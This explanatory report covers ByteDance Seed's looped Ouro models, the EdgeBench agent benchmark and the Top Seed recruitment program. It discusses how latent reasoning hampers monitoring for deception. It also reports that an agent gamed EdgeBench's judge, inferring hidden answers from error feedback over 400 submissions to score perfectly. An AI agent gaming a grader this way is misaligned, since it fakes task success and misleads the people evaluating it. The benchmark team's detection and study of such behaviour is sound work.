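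The team also asked whether latent reasoning determines the answer or, as written reasoning sometimes does, only justifies a choice the model has already made. The model had to judge whether the two questions in each of 1,000 pairs from Quora meant the same thing. Its answer after the second pass matched its answer after the fourth in only 361 cases, which the team took as a sign that later passes help determine the answer. They probably do, but such low agreement on a yes-or-no question could also mean that the second pass was heavily biased toward one answer. The team could not alter the hidden reasoning to see whether the answer changed, which would have been a stronger test.

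Developers now look for deception and cheating partly by reading the reasoning that models write out. Zhu Wenjia expects more of that reasoning to become latent, which would make this harder. Ouro offers a partial substitute because its output step can turn the state after any pass into a provisional answer. A developer could screen that answer before a user sees it, although it wouldn't reveal the reasoning behind it.

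### Looped models outside ByteDance

The looped transformer originated outside ByteDance. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), a paper from eight months before Ouro, describes language models whose four layers looped up to 12 times. Their accuracy rose with the logarithm of the total depth. On basic reasoning tasks, extra depth from looping helped 1.19 times as much as extra depth from new parameters. The results in Ouro's appendix were less favorable to looping, probably because they came from general benchmarks. Ouro's contribution was mostly its scale, which was much larger than that of earlier looped models.

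Others have since gone further in that respect. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice and was pre-trained on 28 trillion tokens. The model is a sign of interest in the design, though Ouro did not necessarily influence it.

The most prominent possible example is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to the explainer *What Is a Looped Transformer?*, The Information reported on 1 September 2026 that Astra loops its hidden state through the same layers. OpenAI released the model two days later, and its president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). According to a forum post, *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, The Information compared the approach to work by Jonas Geiping and colleagues on "recurrent depth".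 Ouro's developers cite the same work and borrowed part of its layer design. If the report is right, it supports Seed Edge's choice of topic, but it doesn't show that OpenAI learned anything from ByteDance.

None of these accounts confirms the report, and Raschka still referred to "architecture rumors" after the release. People also disagreed about whether looping explains why Astra's reasoning is hard to monitor. Sify, an Indian technology site, reports that no public evidence confirms that it does, and that Raschka considers the connection much weaker than some headlines suggested.

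### How EdgeBench measures learning

In *EdgeBench*, Deyao Zhu, Xin Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked how an AI agent's score rises as it works, whereas most tests score only the finished work. The benchmark has 134 tasks: 39 in science and machine learning, 36 in software, 19 in optimization, 19 in professional work, 13 in formal mathematics and eight in games. One task is to rewrite the version-control program git in another programming language, and another is to play the dungeon game NetHack. Human experts' recorded effort averaged 57.2 hours per task.

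An agent has at least 12 hours. It can run its own tests as often as it likes, and it can submit work to a separate judge, which scores the work against hidden criteria and returns feedback. The model's parameters don't change during a run, so the agent learns only through the files, notes and earlier results that remain available to it.

In one run, for example, an agent using GPT-5.5 had to use the detectors' data to reconstruct the published analysis of the first detected gravitational wave. Only 27 of its 224 submissions raised its best score by at least 0.1 points, but that score climbed from 42.8 to 67.0 out of 100. The largest jump came between the fourth and fifth hours, when the agent worked on how it modeled the source of the wave.

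The team tested five models, none of them ByteDance's, and ran each one three times per task. Together with some longer runs, this came to about 38,000 hours. The average scores were:

| Model | After 2 hours | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (preview) | 23.3 | 31.0 |

The order of the top models is somewhat uncertain because they could consider different amounts of text at once. Opus mostly ran with a context of a million tokens, while the other models had about a quarter of that or less. When the team limited Opus to 200,000 tokens on 42 tasks, its score at 12 hours fell by 4.4 points, more than its lead over GPT-5.5.

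An agent's best score can rise without learning, because more attempts give it more chances to get lucky. To separate learning from luck, the team gave Opus 12 hours on each of 17 tasks, both as one continuous run and as six fresh two-hour attempts with only the best one counted. Opus averaged 43.0 in the continuous runs and 36.1 with the separate attempts, which is good evidence that experience within a run helps.

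### The log-sigmoid curve

The EdgeBench team's main claim is that average scores follow a log-sigmoid curve. This means that performance forms an S shape when time is on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the time by the same amount. The formula is

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β).

Here S(t) is the best score reached within t hours, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time when the score reaches half the ceiling, and β sets how steep the curve is.

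For example, a ceiling of 55 points, a midpoint of 0.8 hours and a β of 0.93 roughly reproduce Opus's scores. At two hours, t_mid / t is 0.4, and 0.4 to the power 0.93 is about 0.43, so the predicted score is 55 / 1.43, or about 38.6. The measured score was 39.0. At 12 hours the formula gives 50.9, and the measured score was 51.3. At 24 hours it gives 52.8, so another 12 hours of work would add less than two points.

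The average fit has an R² of 0.998, where 1 would be perfect. This is less impressive than it sounds because the main result rests on only five curves, one per model, each with three adjustable values. The points on each curve are also not independent, since a best-so-far score can never fall, and averaging over 134 tasks smooths out almost all other variation. Individual tasks show long plateaus and sudden jumps, so the curve can't predict how a particular task will go.

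Three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well as the log-sigmoid. Their typical errors were between 0.398 and 0.404 points, compared with 0.390 for the log-sigmoid. A straight line in logarithmic time did clearly worse, at 0.717. The team says the data cannot show which of the closest candidates is best, and it prefers the log-sigmoid for theoretical reasons.

In the team's theory, a task consists of many small parts, and solving one makes related parts easier to solve. Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, fastest at the halfway point, and slow again when little remains. Progress depends on the logarithm of time because each step up in difficulty multiplies the searching required. The theory is plausible, and the comparison with fresh attempts supports the idea that progress builds on itself. But the derivation also assumes that different tasks have similar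 midpoints and speeds, and the team lists several ways real tasks could break its assumptions.

The formula's forecasts are better evidence for it than its fit. It predicted the rest of each 12-hour curve from only the first 6.5 hours, with a typical error below one point. The curves also kept the same shape in longer runs on fewer tasks, with four models on 80 tasks for 28 hours and two models on 18 tasks for 72 hours.

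A second claim, that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months, is weaker because 18 tasks and seven months are a small basis for a long-term trend. The team measured how much a model improved in two hours on each task, and picked these tasks because models started them with similar scores. Learning speed rose about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

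An agent can also raise its score by gaming the judge. While building the tasks, the team saw one agent make more than 400 submissions to a fluid dynamics problem and work out the hidden answers from the errors it got back. It scored a perfect 1.000, while the best submission that used physics scored 0.165. The team changed or removed the affected tasks and limited the feedback, but says these measures do not stop every such attack.

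All the measurements behind the curve are ByteDance's own. In related outside work, *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues start from evaluations in which agents' average success rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens they use. This pattern and the S-curve can both be right, since the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight and one pattern is measured in tokens, the other in hours. Jorgensen and colleagues argue that individual tasks explain such trends better than averages do, whereas the EdgeBench team treats the average as the law.

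ByteDance has released the testing software and 51 of the tasks, with links in ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* announcement. Outsiders can use these to check whether the same shape appears with newer models, but they would also need the other 83 tasks to reproduce the published averages.

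## Top Seed's terms, its recruits and their later careers

ByteDance launched Top Seed in May 2024. ByteDance Seed's web page *Top Seed Talent Program* describes two tracks. One offered full-time posts to new PhD graduates, most recently those graduating between September 2025 and August 2026. The other offered research internships to students due to graduate in September 2025 or later.

In April 2026 Seed opened a broader campus recruitment for 2027 graduates, which replaces Top Seed. ByteDance Seed's *Foundation Model Campus Recruitment* says that Top Seed "will no longer operate as a separate initiative".

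### What ByteDance asked for and promised

Applicants to Top Seed needed deep expertise in one area of AI, which they could show through strong papers or major open-source work. ByteDance also looked for curiosity and a willingness to take on hard problems. It said it valued research potential as much as past achievements, but called those achievements necessary. The 2024 version of ByteDance's page, *Top Seed Talent Program*, put "inherent brilliance" above experience and earlier achievements, so the written criteria later became somewhat stricter.

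Top Seed's research fields for 2026 graduates were language models, computing infrastructure, image and video generation, multimodal understanding, speech, AI for science, and robotics. Some topics, such as training AI to tackle open questions in mathematics, were as ambitious as Seed Edge's. ByteDance's page for the previous year didn't include AI for science or robotics, but it did list the interpretability of language models (working out what happens inside them) and their truthfulness, which are both missing from the 2026 list.

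ByteDance Seed told applicants interested in AI safety to apply instead to Soaring Star, a program outside Seed that also covers search, advertising and hardware. Top Seed still left some room for safety-related work, since the researchers ByteDance presented as possible colleagues included Zhong Wanjun, who worked on "super alignment", and Yan Lin, who now runs Seed's safety and alignment department.

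Interns were to have the same access and resources as full-time employees. They could choose their own topics, work remotely and combine the internship with a university project. ByteDance also encouraged them to publish. The 2024 page had focused more on computing power, data and mentors who would set tailored goals for each recruit.

### The recruitment that replaced Top Seed

The new program accepts undergraduates and master's students as well as PhD students. Candidates usually go through three to five technical interviews and one with human resources. According to ByteDance Seed (2026), the jobs are in four Chinese cities, Singapore, San Jose and Seattle.

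The list of fields no longer includes AI for science but now includes language-model applications, including search and chatbot personality. One of the topics, "Next Paradigm (Edge) Exploration", covers intrinsic rewards, a subject Seed Edge also lists. This is the clearest link between Seed's campus hiring and Seed Edge. Another topic is better distillation, presumably of Seed's own models.

The planned intake has also grown. *字节启动2026届Top Seed校招 计划招募约30位大模型顶尖人才* (心月, 2025) reported a plan to hire about 30 PhD graduates from the class of 2026, and *字节Seed启动大模型校招,全球招募100位2027届AI人才* (心月, 2026) reported a target of about 100 people from the class of 2027. Some of the increase comes from admitting people without PhDs, so Seed is not necessarily seeking three times as many new PhDs. ByteDance has not published how many people it hired.

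*TikTok Owner ByteDance Boosts Campus Hiring by 25%* (Liao, 2025) reported that ByteDance aimed to hire more than 5,000 graduates from the class of 2026. Even Top Seed's larger target of 30 is only about 0.6 percent of that total.

### Pay

*毕业年薪百万，大厂抢人大战* (2026), a China Newsweek report, cites LatePost's figures for Top Seed's pay. New graduates earned about 1.5 million yuan a year in 2024 and 3 to 5 million in 2025, and some core posts passed 6 million (roughly $830,000) in 2026. Leiphone's account is less specific but consistent, reporting packages of a million yuan or more for some PhD graduates.

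Liu Zhiyuan, a professor who helps lead Tsinghua University's natural language processing lab, told China Newsweek that PhD graduates from his group who work on large models can get more than 6 million yuan. Four of the lab's 14 graduates in 2026 went to ByteDance. The pay figure is for the very top of the market and probably includes more than salary. A start-up founder discussing pay for Peking and Tsinghua graduates in *一批北大和清华博士，从字节和腾讯拿到数百万年薪* (2026), a report by the business outlet Yicai, counted stock and options as well as cash.

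*清华博士生被劝弃学入职* (2026), from Tencent News's Shenwang (深网) column, reports lower average pay across big companies' talent programs, at 1 to 2 million yuan in 2025 and 2 to 3 million in 2026. Nie Wei, a recruiter quoted in the article, says an ordinary AI PhD with a relevant internship earns 600,000 to 800,000 yuan. If LatePost is right, a Top Seed recruit could earn several times as much as another new PhD in the same field.

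Top Seed interns reportedly earned 2,000 yuan a day, which was well above the industry standard when Liao reported it in August 2025. By July 2026 an unnamed large company was offering PhD interns from Tsinghua and Peking universities 5,000 yuan a day, according to Shenwang.

Most of ByteDance's rivals have similar programs, including Tencent's Qingyun, Alibaba Star, Huawei's Genius Youth and Baidu's AIDU. Yicai reports that a Qingyun pay scale that circulated online ran from 1 million to more than 3 million yuan, with no upper limit, so although Top Seed's pay was high, rivals could offer nearly as much.

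Seed may also give eligible graduates and outstanding interns "Doubao stock", virtual shares that ByteDance created to keep its AI researchers, according to 心月. Seed's large rivals reportedly do not offer this. The article calls the current grant price very good value, which reads more like recruitment advertising than analysis. ByteDance's own page mentions only an extra incentive program for AI talent, without a price or terms.

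ByteDance has disputed at least one report of a recruit's pay, though the recruit was not a new graduate. After LatePost reported that Guo Daya had joined from DeepSeek, a pay figure of nearly 100 million yuan a year circulated. Hua (2026) recounts in *Zhang Yiming, faithful, expressive, and elegant* that Li Liang, a vice president of ByteDance's Douyin Group, called the figure inaccurate and said that Seed had a unified salary system. Li did not give the real figure.

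Yang Ling, who was in Top Seed as a PhD student at Peking University, thinks pay of several million yuan is easy to justify. A single experiment can occupy hundreds or thousands of chips, and Yang told Yicai that it can cost from a few million yuan to tens of millions. A researcher who prevents one or two failed runs a year therefore covers their own salary. The argument is sound for people who decide which experiments to run but weaker for a recruit who carries out someone else's plan.

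Money may also matter less to candidates than press coverage suggests. Lin Fan, founder of the professional network Maimai, told Shenwang that top candidates care more about computing power and data, the technical direction and their direct manager's ability than about money. Two graduates in the same article turned down higher offers for jobs that better matched their research. Top Seed's promises about resources and choice of topic were therefore an important part of its offer.

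### Zhang Yiming's part in recruiting

Zhang Yiming began meeting AI researchers frequently in the last quarter of 2023, about half a year before Top Seed started. Some of them were still PhD students, according to a LatePost report that Leiphone cites. A person close to Liu's lab told China Newsweek that Zhang invited students from the lab to dinner at home and discussed the details of their papers.

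Both accounts rely on unnamed people, but Zhang Yang, who left ByteDance to found a games company, describes similar behavior in *字节掘金者：最贵的是光环* (2026), an article on Huxiu. He says Zhang Yiming invited him to a meal in May 2026 that lasted more than two hours, and spent most of it asking detailed questions. Zhang Yang had already declined an offer to return to ByteDance and work on Doubao.

Outside ByteDance, Zhang Yiming founded the Zhichun Innovation Center, a private non-profit in Shanghai, with Yu Yong, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The center takes 30 people aged 16 to 18 each year as full-time junior researchers. Zhang appeared in public at its opening in October 2025. TechNode's *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming makes rare public appearance in Shanghai* (2025) reports his view that much of young people's potential remains untapped. Gao Daiheng, a former Alibaba researcher,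 told Shenwang that the competition for high-school students is mostly storytelling and a way to secure talent early.

### Qin Yujia's rise

Qin Yujia has the best-documented career of any Top Seed recruit. He studied electronic engineering and then took a PhD in computer science at Tsinghua. Before joining ByteDance, he worked on ToolBench, which trains and tests language models on using software tools, and on the open-source agent XAgent. He joined Seed through the program in July 2024.

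There he led the development of UI-TARS, a model that operates a computer by identifying the buttons, menus and text boxes on the screen, then clicking and typing. ByteDance Seed reports that the desktop version has more than 10,000 GitHub stars. Users give stars to bookmark software projects, so the count measures interest better than quality.

By 2025 ByteDance was presenting Qin to applicants as one of the researchers they could work with. In August 2026, about two years after he joined, he took over post-training for office and business tasks. The promotion was fast, and his earlier work on agents suited the job.

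Qin's appointment shows that Seed is willing to put a recent graduate in charge of a major department. Top Seed's contribution is harder to judge, since Qin had a strong record before he arrived. Young researchers could also rise quickly without the program. Zeng Yan, who now has a leading role on Seedance, joined AI Lab through ordinary campus hiring in 2021.

### The work ByteDance credits to graduates and interns

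ByteDance Seed also lists these projects, identifying the people behind them only by an initial:

| Project | Credited to | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-SWE-bench | New graduate | Tests whether models can fix real bugs in several programming languages | 1,632 tasks |
| UltraMem | New graduate | Reduces the time a very large model spends fetching parameters from memory | Up to 6 times faster |
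| HybridFlow (veRL) | Intern | Runs reinforcement learning for language models | Up to 20 times the training throughput of earlier systems |
| COMET | Intern | Speeds up the training of models that use only part of their parameters for each token | Millions of GPU hours saved |
| VideoWorld | Intern | Learns about the world from video | Published after a three-year internship |

This is serious research, since all three intern projects passed review at well-known conferences and COMET runs in ByteDance's own training clusters. The speed figures are less informative because they are the top of a range, which for HybridFlow starts at 1.5 times, and they depend on which older system the developers chose for comparison.

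Some of this work may not have come from Top Seed. 心月 calls only the leader of Multi-SWE-bench a Top Seed recruit and describes the leaders of UI-TARS and UltraMem as recent graduates. UltraMem may still have come from the program, since Qin, who led UI-TARS, did come through it. VideoWorld is more doubtful because its first author had been an intern for three years when the page appeared in 2025, and so must have started around 2022, well before Top Seed existed.

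The page for the new recruitment gives more examples, including a graduate with less than a year's experience who worked on the pre-training architecture of Seedance 2.0. It also describes an intern who used reinforcement learning to combine several specialized abilities in Seed's main model. The page doesn't name these people or link them to individual papers, so outsiders can't easily check how much they contributed.

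ByteDance picked all of these cases to attract applicants. Nobody outside the company can tell whether they are typical without knowing how many people joined, how many stayed and what the others did. Even a full list of results would not show whether the program works better than ordinary hiring, because people who already have excellent papers would probably do well either way.

### Who stays and who leaves

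ByteDance has published some retention evidence, but it covers all campus hires. At the all-staff meeting on 6 August 2026, the manager responsible for performance and incentives said that campus hires get better reviews and faster promotion than the company average. They are also much less likely to have left after three years, according to *字节年内二开全员会* (2026), TMTPost's account of the meeting. The account gives no percentages, and the three-year comparison can't include any full-time Top Seed recruits because the program was only 27 months old.

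No public source shows how many of the roughly 70 people who left Seed in the year to April 2026 had joined through Top Seed. A recruiter interviewed by Tech星球 in *字节腾讯阿里AI人才大迁徙* (2026) thinks ByteDance's departures look worse than they are because its AI teams are so big. But the same recruiter considers the teams at DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi more stable, which size alone wouldn't explain.

Some of the people meant to guide recruits have left. TMTPost (2025) reported that Tian Zhi, a mentor in the program, left in 2025. Feng Jiashi, another senior researcher featured on the program's pages, now works for Tencent.

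Top Seed recruits have an obvious temptation to leave for start-ups. Huxiu counts 70 to 80 founders from ByteDance since 2023, and an investor who used to work there considers Seed's young researchers the most valuable because they do the hands-on work. Huxiu does not identify any of the founders it names as a Top Seed recruit. The program may be too young for many of its recruits to have started companies.

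Yang Ling, a named recruit, left for academic research. After his PhD he became a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton, and he is now an assistant professor at Peking University. He told Yicai that interns at ByteDance play important roles and may work directly on training models, which supports the program page's description of them. But he also warned that new PhDs who go straight into core jobs at big technology companies can replace the previous generation and then be replaced by someone smarter two years later. This was one of his reasons for choosing a university.

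Zhang Chi did not come through Top Seed, but he gives a rare first-hand account of research at Seed in a podcast interview (Che, *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*). He arrived in 2025 with several years' experience and joined a team trying to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The atmosphere was relaxed, with one group meeting a week, although researchers knew that weak benchmark results would count against them. After the team reached silver-medal level that summer, it had to help improve the main model's mathematics, which Zhang found less interesting. He left for Peking University after about a year.

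He also said the fastest chips went to the most important teams, such as pre-training and post-training, while other teams used the H20, a less powerful Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. An intern on one of those other teams could therefore have the same resources as its full-time staff but much less computing power than the people training Seed's main models.
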